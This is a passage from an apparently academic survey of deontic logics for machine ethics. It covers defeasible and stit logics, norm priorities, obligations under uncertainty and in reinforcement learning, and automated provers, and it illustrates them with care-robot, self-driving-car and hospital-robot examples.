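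The skeptical method from input/output logic is another option. *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* (Hansen, 2007) calls one of its results a "disjunctive solution," in which you ought to obey one or the other of two clashing commands. This gives Sartre's student some guidance, because it rules out fleeing to Switzerland, but it gives the robot none, because "enter or don't enter" is a tautology.

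### Duties that hold by default

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross of the letter puzzle) offered a different account of conflicts in 1930. He held that keeping a promise or helping someone in need is a prima facie duty, which binds you unless a stronger duty overrides it. On this account, SDL may still be right about what you ought to do all things considered, but it does not explain how prima facie duties determine this.

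Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, can represent rules that have exceptions. A default rule p ⇒ q allows you to conclude q from p unless something blocks the step. New information can therefore remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Horty interprets the premise of a default as a reason for its conclusion and ranks the defaults by strength. In an example from Jonathan Dancy, whose attack on moral principles Horty was answering, borrowing a book from you gives me a reason to return it to you, but I lose that reason if I discover that you stole it from the library.

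Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, sets out Horty's definitions. A scenario S is a set of defaults that the agent relies on. Relative to S and the facts, a default can be:

- triggered, if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of S;
- conflicted, if the negation of its conclusion follows from them;
- defeated, if there are stronger triggered defaults that could replace weaker ones in S, so that the result is consistent and implies the negation of its conclusion.

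A default is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. The agent builds a proper scenario step by step, starting with no defaults and adding at each step those triggered by the previous ones, provided that the finished scenario neither conflicts with nor defeats them. The agent's obligations are the conclusions of a proper scenario and whatever follows from them together with the facts.

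When the patient has fallen and norm 4 is the stronger norm, the only proper scenario contains norm 4, and the robot ought to enter. If the norms are unranked, there are two proper scenarios, one for entering and one for staying out. Sartre's student also has two. The number of proper scenarios thus distinguishes this exception, which has one, from a dilemma. The approach handles violations less well. If the robot has entered for no reason, e is one of the facts, so norm 1 is conflicted and drops out as though there had been an exception.

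Reasons can also fail without being outweighed. Nair and Horty follow the philosopher John Pollock in distinguishing rebutting from undercutting. A stronger reason for the opposite conclusion rebuts the original reason, while evidence that the original reason is no good undercuts it. If a sensor reports a fall and an engineer then says that the sensor is broken, the engineer's statement removes a reason to think the patient has fallen, but gives no reason to think the patient is standing. Ranking norms by importance does not cover such cases.

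### The Order Puzzle

Even when every norm has a rank, the ranking may not settle what to do. Horty's Order Puzzle is about a Corporal O'Reilly, who has three orders for the winter. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, use it to compare three procedures:

- The Captain, who ranks lowest, orders that the heat be on.
- The Major orders that the window be closed.
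- The Colonel, who ranks highest, orders that the window be open whenever the heat is on.

It is winter. The three procedures give three answers:

| Procedure | What O'Reilly ought to do | Whose order he disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | turn the heat on, keep the window closed | the Colonel's |
| Reduction | turn the heat on, open the window | the Major's |
| Optimization | keep the window closed | the Captain's, if he leaves the heat off |

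Greedy repeatedly applies the strongest norm whose condition already holds, unless that norm clashes with what has been derived so far. At first only the Major's and the Captain's orders apply, so Greedy adopts both. Once the heat is on, the Colonel's order to open the window also applies, but Greedy rejects it because it clashes with what has already been derived.

Reduction starts from a guess about the final duties. It treats every norm that would apply under that guess as unconditional, applies the strongest first, and keeps the guess if this produces the same duties. If we guess that the heat should be on and the window open, all three orders apply. The Colonel's order overrides the Major's and is compatible with the Captain's, so the guess is confirmed. Horty's definitions give the same answer.

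Optimization goes through the orders from highest rank to lowest and keeps each one that O'Reilly can obey together with those already kept. It keeps the Colonel's and the Major's orders but not the Captain's, because nobody can obey all three in winter. It then applies the two orders it kept, but the Colonel's has no effect because neither requires the heat to be on.

Greedy's answer is hard to defend, since O'Reilly ends up disobeying his highest-ranking officer. The choice between Reduction and Optimization is less clear. The argument for Reduction is that the Captain's order is legitimate and does not itself conflict with the Major's, and once it is in force, the Colonel's order takes priority over the Major's. The argument for Optimization is that O'Reilly can satisfy both senior officers by leaving the heat off.

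Hansen gives an example with the same structure in which Optimization looks clearly right. You are going to a party. Your mother, whom you rank highest, tells you not to drive if you drink. Your best friend asks you to drive, and an acquaintance asks you to have a drink. Under Reduction, you ought to drink and leave your friend without a driver. Hansen thinks you should clearly drive and refuse the drink. If that is right, anyone who prefers Reduction for O'Reilly has to explain how the army case differs. The ranking alone cannot explain the difference, so a designer who has ranked every norm still has to choose a procedure.

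### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute introduced in the 1980s, uses a simpler kind of proof. Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, describe its standard form. A theory has these parts:

- Facts, which are beyond dispute, such as "the patient has fallen".
- Strict rules, whose conclusions hold whenever their conditions do. Anyone in the bedroom is in the house.
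- Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, whose conclusions hold unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats them.
- Defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one.
- A superiority relation, where r > s means that rule r prevails over rule s if they conflict.

In the deontic version by Governatori and colleagues, a rule marked ⇒O makes its conclusion obligatory. To prove O q from such rules, a program goes through three steps:

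1. Find an applicable rule for O q, which means a strict or defeasible rule whose conditions the program has already proved.
2. List the counter-rules, which are all the rules against O q, including defeaters.
3. Discard or defeat each counter-rule. The program can discard a rule if it has shown that one of the rule's conditions is unprovable. To defeat a rule, it needs an applicable rule for O q that is superior to it.

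The superior rule in step 3 can differ from the rule in step 1, so several rules can together defeat the opposing rules. Conclusions that follow from facts and strict rules alone need not pass this test.

The care robot's norms become four defeasible rules, with a for "the robot announces itself" and f for "the patient has fallen":

- r1: ⇒O not-e
- r2: not-e ⇒O not-a
- r3: e ⇒O a
- r4: f ⇒O e
- Superiority: r4 > r1

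Suppose the patient has fallen and the robot is outside. To prove O e, the program finds r4, which is applicable because f is a fact. The only counter-rule is r1. It has no conditions, so the program cannot discard it, but r4 defeats it, so the robot ought to enter. If the program tries to prove O not-e, it finds r1, but it can neither discard r4 nor find a rule for O not-e that is superior to r4, so the proof fails.

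| Situation | Facts | r4 > r1? | Obligations proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | not-e | yes | O not-e, O not-a |
| Violation | e | yes | O not-e, O a |
| Exception | f, not-e | yes | O e, O not-a |
| Unresolved conflict | f, not-e | no | O not-a |

The logic separates all three situations. After the violation, O not-e still holds although e is a fact. In the exception, O not-a lasts only until the robot goes in, when r3 applies instead of r2. The program also avoids the pragmatic oddity, since each of its rules concludes a single duty and nothing combines "stay out" with "announce yourself". *Avoiding pragmatic oddity* notes that giving up aggregation is the simplest way to avoid it, but that some restricted form of aggregation still seems desirable, as Smith's case suggests.

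The last row is more worrying because, with no ranking, r1 and r4 block each other, and the program proves neither a duty to enter nor a duty to stay out. Both options are only weakly permitted, like the U-turn in the example from Governatori and colleagues. A robot that may do whatever its norms do not forbid could therefore leave the patient on the floor. To prevent this, the program has to check whether an act is permitted because no rule covers it or because two rules block each other.

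Missing information can have a similar effect. The program treats f as unprovable if f is not a fact and no rule supports it. If the fall sensor fails, the robot discards r4 and proves that it ought to stay out.

Defeaters are useful when information should cancel a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. For example, a designer could add a defeasible rule that the patient has fallen if the sensor reports a fall, and a defeater that blocks this conclusion if the sensor is broken. But the defeater applies to every rule for that conclusion, so if a nurse also reports the fall, the designer has to make the rule about nurses' reports superior to the defeater.

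Exceptions to rules can also have exceptions. Di Florio and colleagues use the example of a law that forbids credit activities, allows them for people with a licence, and forbids them again for people who are banned, which includes anyone insolvent. If someone is insolvent but has a licence, the program first proves that the person is banned. The rule about bans then applies and defeats the rule about licences, so the prohibition stands.

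### Repair chains and computing time

Some norms specify what to do if you break them. Governatori and colleagues write these as a chain, a ⊗ b, which means "do a; failing that, do b". The second obligation comes into force only if the first is in force and unfulfilled.

In their example, a contract requires a customer to pay an invoice within seven days, failing that to pay with 5% interest, and failing that to pay with 10% interest. Suppose a customer misses the deadline and doesn't pay the 5% interest, but then pays with 10% interest. If the contract is represented as three separate rules, the customer has violated two of them. If it is represented as a single chain, the customer has complied, though to a lower degree than by paying on time, which is closer to the legal view.

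For the care robot, the chain ⇒O not-e ⊗ a could replace r1 and r3. Under the chain, a robot that enters for no reason ought to announce itself. After a fall, however, r4 defeats the duty to stay out, so entering violates no duty and the chain does not require an announcement. Under r3, the robot ought to announce itself in both cases, so a designer who replaces r3 with the chain needs a separate rule if the robot should call out to a fallen patient.

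Making amends for a violation is also harder to count as compliance here than in a contract. Interest may fully compensate a seller for late payment, but an announcement does not undo an intrusion. The log should therefore record which obligation in the chain the robot satisfied.

These logics are attractive partly because they are fast to compute. In 2001 Michael Maher proved that a program can compute all the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory in time proportional to the theory's size. Governatori and colleagues also obtained a linear bound for their extension with permissions and repair chains. Provers such as SPINdle make use of this efficiency. Constrained input/output logic is much harder to compute.

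This speed requires a less expressive language. The conditions and conclusions are simple statements or their negations, so a robot cannot store the fact that a door or a window is open if it doesn't know which. Predicting whether a conclusion will last is also harder. Di Florio and colleagues call an explanation stable if no additional facts would overturn it. A licence explains why someone may engage in credit activities, but the explanation is unstable because the person could turn out to be insolvent. Checking stability is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

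### Who supplies the ranking?

The main objection to all these logics is that the moral conclusion depends on a ranking someone has to supply. The robot enters because someone wrote r4 > r1, and if they had written r1 > r4, it would have proved just as rigorously that it ought to stay outside. W. D. Ross thought that no general rules settle which of two prima facie duties is stronger, and that people have to judge each case. If he was right, a fixed ranking will sometimes be wrong however carefully someone writes it.

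Ranking the norms also takes effort. Forty norms form 780 pairs, and although most pairs never conflict, someone has to find those that do. Gerhard Brewka complained in *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* (1994) that existing systems either required engineers to state every relevant priority or relied on specificity alone. He proposed expressing priorities in the logic itself so that a program could reason about them. This saves work, but someone still has to supply the principles from which the program derives them.

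Specificity, the principle that the rule with the narrower condition wins, is the easiest to automate. It gives the right result in the asparagus example and for the care robot, since norm 1 always applies and norm 4 applies only after a fall. But if another norm forbids entering while the patient is dressing, and the patient falls while dressing, neither condition is narrower than the other, so specificity cannot resolve the conflict. It cannot resolve the conflict Sartre's student faces either.

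Another option is to rank norms by their source, as armies rank orders and legal systems put constitutions above statutes. This gives the ranking some legitimacy, because the designer no longer chooses it alone. But the source of a norm is a poor guide to its importance in a particular case. If a hospital's rules always outrank a patient's requests, a trivial rule about cleaning schedules will override a request for privacy.

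The remaining option is to leave the conflict unresolved and report it. This is the most honest response when the designers do not know the answer, and it works well if there is time to ask. Bringsjord and colleagues planned for their robots to stop and wait for a human in such cases. But a robot that waits outside the bedroom is following norm 1 and leaving the patient on the floor.

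## What ought to be the case and what an agent ought to do

Suppose the patient's house has a rule that the front door ought to be shut at night. In the notation used so far, this is O p, where p stands for "the front door is shut". The formula does not identify who must shut the door. The obligation is met whether the robot shuts the door, the nurse shuts it or the wind blows it closed. If the door stays open all night, the formula does not show whether the robot or the nurse failed in a duty.

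Philosophers therefore distinguish what ought to be from what someone ought to do. To express what the robot ought to do, logicians add an operator for agency. Let [r: p] mean "the robot sees to it that p". Two duties that sound alike then come apart:

- O [r: p]: the robot ought to see to it that the door is shut.
- O not-[r: not-p]: the robot ought not to see to it that the door is open.

Suppose a visitor leaves the door open. A robot whose only obligation is not to open the door can leave it open, but a robot that must see to it that the door is shut has to shut it.

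But O [r: p] may demand too much. If the nurse shuts the door first, the robot has not seen to it that the door is shut, so strictly speaking it has violated its duty, although nobody would complain. McNamara avoids this problem by treating the duty to be a certain way, such as being at home at noon, as more basic than the duty to bring something about.

Both formulas rest on a proposal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Meinong-Chisholm reduction, which holds that an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be the case that the agent does it. If the proposal is right, a logic of "ought to be" and a logic of agency are together enough to represent "ought to do".

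### Branching time and "sees to it that"

Stit logic, named after the initials of "sees to it that", uses the same tree of possible futures as the temporal logics of broken promises. Its main notions are these:

- A moment is a point in the tree.
- A history is a complete path through the tree, with one past and one future.
- A choice open to an agent at a moment is a set of histories through that moment, namely those that remain possible once the agent has acted.

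An agent's choices at a moment do not overlap, and together they cover every history that passes through that moment. If two histories separate only later, no choice can separate them now. One agent's choice cannot rule out any choice available to another agent at the same moment.

Under the Chellas stit operator, named after Brian Chellas, an agent sees to it that p on a given history if p is true on every history in the choice the agent makes there. Oddly, this means that everyone always sees to it that two and two make four. A stricter operator, deliberative stit, also requires p to be false on at least one history through the moment, so that the agent could have failed to guarantee p.

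### Horty's gamble

In 2001 John Horty used stit logic to attack the Meinong-Chisholm reduction. In his example, someone has $5 and can either stake it or keep it:

| History | Choice | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | gamble | $10 |
| h2 | gamble | $0 |
| h3 | don't gamble | $5 |

On h1 the agent sees to it that they gamble, but not that they win, because h2 belongs to the same choice. If more money is better, h1 is the best history. SDL treats whatever is true in the best worlds as obligatory, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. By the reduction, the agent ought to gamble. But this is bad advice for someone who doesn't know the odds, since they could lose everything they have.

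Horty's alternative compares choices instead of histories. One choice is at least as good as a second if, whatever the other agents do, every possible outcome of the first is at least as good as every possible outcome of the second. The first dominates the second if it is at least as good as the second, but the second is not at least as good as the first. An agent ought to see to it that p if every undominated choice guarantees p.

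For example, suppose the patient has fallen and the nurse may or may not decide to come. The numbers show how good each outcome is:

| | Nurse comes | Nurse doesn't come |
|---|---|---|
| Robot enters | 10 | 6 |
| Robot stays out | 8 | 0 |

Whatever the nurse does, entering is better than staying out, so entering dominates and the robot ought to enter. Staying out can turn out better, since 8 is more than 6, but only if the nurse acts differently in the two cases. In the gamble, neither choice dominates the other, because $5 is less than $10 but more than nothing. The agent therefore has no duty to gamble or to refrain.

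Some critics reply that Horty has refuted only one account of "ought to be". Jan Broersen and Leendert van der Torre, and separately McNamara, questioned whether the objection still works if O p means something other than that p is true in the best worlds. Sven Danielsson argued that very similar problems arise where nobody acts at all. Replacing the gambler with the weather gives such a case. If a storm could end a drought or wash away the village, the best history contains a storm, but it seems wrong to conclude that there ought to be one. This suggests that the mistake is looking only at the best outcomes. A designer has to avoid it whether or not "ought to do" can be reduced to "ought to be".

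Horty's "ought" still obeys the axioms of SDL, so Ross's paradox remains.

### The duties of a self-driving car

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, applied Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel's Mobileye division wrote for self-driving cars. One rule is that right-of-way is given, not taken. An obvious translation is that each car ought to see to it that either it doesn't proceed or every other car has given way. Suppose a car skids on a wet road and cannot help proceeding. If the rule is still in force, the car ought to see to it that every other car gives way, which is unreasonable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore switched to a rule that a car does not proceed if it has not been granted right-of-way. But this rule is equivalent to "it doesn't proceed or it has been granted right-of-way", so a skidding car still ought to see to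 it that it has right-of-way.

Their main criticism is that the Mobileye proposal makes a car responsible only for avoiding accidents that involve itself. A car that brakes repeatedly can make the car behind it do the same, until a third car hits the second. The proposal lets the first car refrain from refraining from causing such an accident. In deliberative stit logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it, so the proposal permits the car to cause the accident. Mobileye could answer that its rules don't cover these accidents, and that leaving them out doesn't permit them. But that answer doesn't solve the problem if the car's software allows whatever the rules don't forbid.

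Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that tests whether a car's controller has a given obligation. The controller is a diagram of states and actions, with a number on each transition for how good it is. To test for a duty to see to it that p, the program:

1. computes the best and worst value of any run that starts with each available action;
2. discards an action if even its best run is worse than the worst run of some other action;
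3. checks whether p holds on every run that starts with a remaining action, using a model checker, a program that searches all the states the controller can reach.

If p passes, the controller has the obligation, although it may still fail to meet it.

They tried this on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. In almost every state, the car had no duty to avoid a collision, because another driver can always hit it. It lacked this duty even on the condition that no collision occurs. Under Horty's definition, agents have a duty to bring something about only if their best choices guarantee it, and no car can guarantee by itself that there will be no collision. Stit logic can assign the duty to all the drivers as a group, but most people would say that each driver has it too. A weaker rule, that a car must not deliberately see to a collision, applies to each car, but it forbids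 only actions that make a collision certain, and reckless driving usually makes one only likely.

In a modified controller, the second car usually avoids collisions, so a collision is a danger only when the first car refuses to yield and the second drives aggressively. When yielding has a high value, the merging car has a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. If the values are changed so that not yielding is also optimal, the car loses this duty and gains permission to ensure that it drives non-defensively.

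Duties can also lapse over time. Suppose you ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and you do not go today. You would expect that you ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proved this on the assumption that what you did today was one of your optimal choices. The proof works because an optimal choice already guarantees a visit on one of the two days, so if you did not go today, it is settled that you will go tomorrow. The case where you did the wrong thing today but could still make up for it is more worrying, because the duty then carries over only in models that meet an extra condition.

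### When the agent does not know the facts

Horty's comparison depends on what is possible at a moment, whether or not the agent knows which moment it is. The miners puzzle, which Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010, shows why this matters. Ten miners are trapped together, either in shaft A or in shaft B, and you don't know which. Flood water is rising, and you have enough sandbags to block one shaft. These are the numbers of miners who survive:

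| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

It seems that you ought to block neither shaft. But if the miners are in A, you ought to block A, and if they are in B, you ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so you ought to block one of the shafts.

A common response is to distinguish two senses of "ought". The objective sense depends on the facts, including those you don't know, while the informational sense depends on your evidence. Objectively, you ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Given your information, you ought to block neither, even though this is certain to be objectively wrong.

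Horty's dominance "ought" gives the objective answer. The miners' location is already settled, so a situation with the miners in A and one with the miners in B are different moments. If they are in A, blocking A saves ten people and dominates the alternatives. Adapting the definition to pool the moments that the agent cannot tell apart, and treating the miners' location like another agent's choice, would not produce a duty to leave the shafts open. No action would dominate any other, since each does better than each of its rivals in one of the two possible locations. Deriving the duty requires some way of weighing the outcomes in one location against those in the other.

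A machine can act only on the informational "ought", but the objective one still matters to its designers. If the robot could look into a shaft before the water arrived, it could save ten miners for certain instead of nine. A log that recorded only informational duties would show no fault by the robot even if it had ignored a sensor that would have located the miners.

### Obligations from expected value

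The usual way to weigh the columns is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking either one has an expected value of 5, while blocking neither has an expected value of 9.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) builds Deontic Action Model Logic on this idea. Each possible world has a number for how desirable it is, and the agent treats all worlds it cannot rule out as equally likely. The agent simulates each available action, works out which worlds would remain possible and averages their values. An action is obligatory if no alternative has a higher average. In the miners puzzle, the logic makes it obligatory to block neither shaft.

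The logic also covers what people know about each other's knowledge. Alice, a hospital worker, must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works unless the patient has a certain allergy, in which case it never does. The second works 40% of the time either way. The patient has the allergy, but Alice doesn't know. Given her information, the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second only 40, so she ought to give the first drug, which won't work. Her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy, and also knows that Alice would have a duty to give the second drug if Alice knew about it. Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to tell her.

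Cignarale's main theorems are that the axioms prove all and only the valid formulas. The method is to translate every formula about obligation into an equivalent one without it. As printed, though, the axiom for negation is wrong. It makes an action obligatory under the condition not-q exactly when the agent can do the action and the action is not obligatory under the condition q, where the condition describes how things are after the action. If q is a contradiction, no action is obligatory under q, so the axiom makes every available action obligatory under not-q, including blocking a shaft at random. To fix this, the axiom must also require that no alternative has a higher expected value, as Cignarale's own definition of obligation does.

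Ties are also a problem. With even odds, gambling and not gambling in Horty's example are both worth $5 on average. Cignarale's logic makes every best action obligatory, so the agent ought to gamble and also ought not to. Under Horty's definition, a duty must hold under every undominated choice, so a tie leaves the agent free to do either. Using expected value also brings back a version of the result Horty objected to, because if the chance of winning rises to 60%, gambling is worth $6 on average and the agent has a duty to gamble. That duty is sensible for a firm making thousands of small bets, but less so for someone staking their last $5.

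### Learning agents with duties

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Neufeld objects in a dissertation that attempts to make such agents ethical largely ignore the complexities of normative reasoning. Stit logic suits these agents well because they already maximize expected value. Researchers usually describe an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and a reward for each state. A policy picks an action for every state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas showed how to unfold such a process into a branching tree, so that the optimal policies are exactly the optimal strategies in the tree. The agent has a duty to see to it that p if p holds when it follows an optimal policy.

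*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses this logic to restrict what an agent learns. In its example, a care robot gets more reward the faster it helps someone shower, makes breakfast and reminds them to take their medicine. The quickest order might break the social norms that breakfast usually comes after the shower and medicine after breakfast, except on fasting days. Makarova and Abbas therefore keep the norms out of the reward and write them as a separate formula, such as "with probability at least 0.85, the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches its goal".

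Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. It then goes through the states one at a time, switching to an action if it would earn more reward than the current one and keep the probability high enough. It stops when no switch helps. They proved that the result always satisfies the formula and that no single permitted switch can improve it, though changing several actions at once might.

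This limitation showed up in very small tests. The algorithm found the best policy on a problem with four states. On a grid with six states, where the robot needed at least a 30% chance of reaching a target, it settled on a policy that met this norm but was worth 26.03, while the best one was worth 78.71. Makarova and Abbas then let the algorithm sometimes try random actions. For the formula about the hazard, it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the best setting.

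### Does this only restate the reward?

One objection to deriving an agent's obligations from its reward is that these obligations only restate the designer's preferences in moral language, so designers cannot learn anything about ethics from them. If an agent's duties are whatever its best actions guarantee, then an agent that maximizes its reward always does its duty. For example, a car rewarded for cutting in would have a duty to cut in.

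The theory has no good answer to this if it is meant as an account of what cars really ought to do. But the translation can still be useful, because designers do not always know what they have rewarded. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022) argues that a choice of reward builds in ethical and social values that ought to be made explicit. Suppose, for example, that the highway controller drives an ambulance that sometimes needs to leave the highway early. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adjusted the numbers to make polite cruising the best action, the ambulance lost its permission to leave at the first opportunity. Nobody had written a rule against leaving early, and a designer could easily have missed that one followed from a number meant to encourage polite driving.

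Finding such a mistake requires some other idea of what the ambulance ought to do. Scheutz and Little get one by having an agent learn from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted. Makarova and Abbas have the designer write the norm directly, but they acknowledge a difficulty with this. In stit logic, obligations are supposed to come from values, so there should be a second, moral reward that the agent maximizes by complying with the norm. But defining that reward requires specifying which histories are good, and the natural way to do that is to write down the norm again.

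## Computer programs that reason about obligations

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted robots to act only on a proof that the action is permissible, so they needed a program that could find such proofs. In 2005 they encoded rules of inference for Horty's stit logic in Athena, a system for writing and checking proofs. A year later they illustrated the method with a hospital staffed largely by robots.

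### Two robots and four ethical codes

Two robots work nights in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support who will probably recover, and could switch the machine off to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. The other looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The overseers can choose among four codes:

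| Code | Duty about life support | Duty about the painkiller | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | end it | none | no |
| Harsh, extended | end it | delay it | no |
| Benevolent | none | don't delay it | no |
| Benevolent, extended | don't end it | don't delay it | yes |

The best outcome, in which neither robot does harm, follows only from the extended benevolent code. This is expected, because that code forbids exactly the two harmful acts. The more useful result is that the plain benevolent code fails because it has no rule about life support, a gap that would be hard to spot in a large code. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a real robot might need up to four million formulas, and thought that theorem provers could already handle sets of that size quickly enough.

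A prover cannot detect a mismatch between a formula and its English meaning. The paper's English version of the extended harsh code assigns the duty to delay the painkiller to the wrong robot, although the formula is correct.

The proof also assumes that the robots meet their "stringent" obligations, meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. In Horty's logic, this is as strong as assuming that the robots meet all their obligations. Whether an agent has an obligation at a given moment does not depend on what the agent then chooses, so each of its choices guarantees that it has the obligation, which makes every obligation stringent.

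In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) repeated the example in SDL without this premise. They too found, using their prover, that only the extended benevolent code passes. They describe the code as ensuring the best outcome, but they proved only that this outcome holds in every acceptable world. This means that the outcome ought to happen, but a robot could still violate the code and switch off the machine.

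### Writing one logic inside another

Encoding a logic's rules of inference by hand takes work, and a designer who changes to another logic has to start again. Semantical embedding avoids this by defining what the formulas mean in a stronger logic that already has good provers. The stronger logic is usually higher-order logic, in which one can make general statements about functions and properties as well as about individual things. For SDL, the embedding goes as follows:

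1. Introduce a collection of worlds and a relation R, where R w v means that world v is acceptable from world w.
2. Treat each sentence as a function from worlds to truth values. If e stands for "the robot enters uninvited", then e w is true if the robot enters in world w.
3. Define "not", "and" and the other connectives world by world. For example, not-p is true at w if p w is false.
4. Define obligation in one line: O = λp. λw. ∀v (R w v → p v).
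5. Add seriality as an axiom: for every world w there is a world v such that R w v.
6. Call a formula valid if it is true at every world.

In step 4, λ marks an input to the function and ∀v means "for every world v". O takes a sentence p and a world w, and returns "true" if p is true at every world acceptable from w. The care robot's first norm, O not-e, then becomes ∀v (R w v → not e v), which contains no deontic symbols, so a general theorem prover can work with it. Axiom K follows from the definition alone, and the no-conflict axiom follows from the definition and seriality together.

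Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, use this technique in the proof assistant Isabelle. One of its tools, Sledgehammer, sends a problem to several automatic provers, while another, Nitpick, searches for a countermodel. Changing the logic mostly means changing the definition of O. For Hansson's conditional obligation, it becomes:

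O(q | p) = λw. ∀v ((p v and ∀u (p u → v ≥ u)) → q v)

Here v ≥ u means that v is at least as good as u, so q must be true in every p-world that is at least as good as all the others. The embedding of Åqvist's system E takes about 30 lines of code. Benzmüller and colleagues used it to prove in Isabelle that if the ranking of worlds is transitive, an obligation carries over to any permitted condition. Nitpick found a model in which obligations carry over although the ranking is not transitive, so the two properties are not equivalent.

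An embedding is faithful if it makes exactly the same formulas valid as the original logic. Benzmüller and colleagues treat a proof of faithfulness as the main requirement for any new embedding, and the embedding of E meets it. They also recommend testing each embedding on standard examples, because a proof on paper does not rule out mistakes in the code.

### LogiKEy and a data-protection rule

Benzmüller and colleagues built the LogiKEy framework on this technique. Its three layers are deontic logics, ethical or legal theories written in those logics, and applications, such as a smart home that checks its actions against the theories. If an application gives absurd answers, the designer can revise the theory or replace the logic. The logics encoded by then included SDL, system E and Carmo and Jones's logic, and first experiments covered simple-minded and basic output from input/output logic.

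One of their examples combines the GDPR with a contract:

1. Personal data ought to be processed lawfully.
2. If a company has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
3. If it has processed them lawfully, it ought to keep them, as the contract requires.
4. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

These sentences have the same structure as Chisholm's. In SDL, Nitpick found no model for them, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. The provers also derived that the company ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought to keep them, and that someone called Mary ought to be killed. In system E, Nitpick found a model of the four sentences, and the duty to kill Mary no longer followed.

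The published queries for system E do not include whether the company ought to erase the data. In that system, the company still has an unconditional duty to keep Peter's data and no unconditional duty to erase them, just as the care robot still has an unconditional duty to keep silent after entering the bedroom. To get the right advice, a program must first identify the violation and then derive what the company ought to do given that the processing was unlawful.

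### Gewirth's argument and the limits of the provers

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller applied the same approach to an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth held that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. Since people need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, they must regard both as necessary goods and claim a right to them. He concluded that every agent has this right, because the same reasoning applies to every agent.

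Fuenmayor and Benzmüller extended Carmo and Jones's logic with quantifiers and a treatment of the word "I", which refers to whoever is speaking. They defined a right to something as an obligation on others not to interfere with it. The provers revealed some minor problems in the argument, and after repairs Isabelle verified the whole derivation.

The most disputed part of Gewirth's argument is the step from needing something to having a right to it. The formal version uses an axiom about goodness to conclude that I ought to pursue my freedom and well-being if I consider them necessary goods. Critics can still reject this axiom, but they can no longer say that the conclusion doesn't follow.

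Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can determine for every formula whether it is valid. When the provers run out of time, the formula may be invalid, or its proof may be too hard to find. A countermodel would show that the formula is invalid, but Nitpick searches only finite models. Paul Meder, a master's student, encountered this limit with a temporal stit logic that requires infinite models.

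These limits do not affect every problem. System E is decidable, and the embedding can turn decidable problems into higher-order ones that remain decidable. Specialized algorithms can also guarantee an answer. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) presents one for a family of stit logics. The algorithm detects loops in the search, so it always stops. If a robot acts only after proving that an action is permissible, a search that never ends prevents the action just as a prohibition would.

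### Other reasoners

Other programs give up some of this flexibility for speed, or use a richer language for what agents think and intend:

| Approach | What it can express | Speed | Conflicting norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding in higher-order logic | most deontic logics, with quantifiers | may never answer | depends on the logic |
| Description logic | SDL | always answers; seconds on small examples | contradiction |
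| SPINdle | defeasible rules about simple statements | time proportional to the size of the theory | superiority relation |
| Answer set programming | rules about listed actions | seconds per game of Pac-Man | levels and weights |
| Cognitive calculus | duties, beliefs, intentions and events | may never answer | depends on the principles added |

Description logics are languages for defining categories and the relations between their members. Furbach and colleagues treat worlds as individuals and acceptability as a relation between them, so that O p describes a world whose acceptable worlds all belong to the category p. Their prover, Hyper, took 0.048 seconds on the hospital example, or about 2.6 seconds including the translation. To test whether a norm is redundant, the user replaces it with its negation and has Hyper check the result. If the result is inconsistent, the norm follows from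 the others. Their method still uses SDL, so Furbach and colleagues suggest adding defeasible logic to handle inconsistent norms.

In answer set programming (ASP), a solver searches for answer sets, the consistent combinations of facts that the rules support. A hard constraint excludes a combination, while a weak constraint only attaches a penalty to it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) expresses each norm as a weak constraint that penalizes answer sets where the obligation is missing. Each penalty has a priority level, and the solver minimizes penalties at the highest level first. If a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner but her child needs to go to hospital, the duty to the child takes precedence because it has the higher level. Penalties on the same level can have different weights, so three minor duties can carry the same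 total weight as a major one.

The encoding has a hard constraint against doing anything forbidden. If a cottage already has a fence, the solver therefore has to drop the ban on fences, leaving only the duty to make the fence white. The violation then appears only as a penalty, so a robot that used this method would have to log the penalties as well as the duties.

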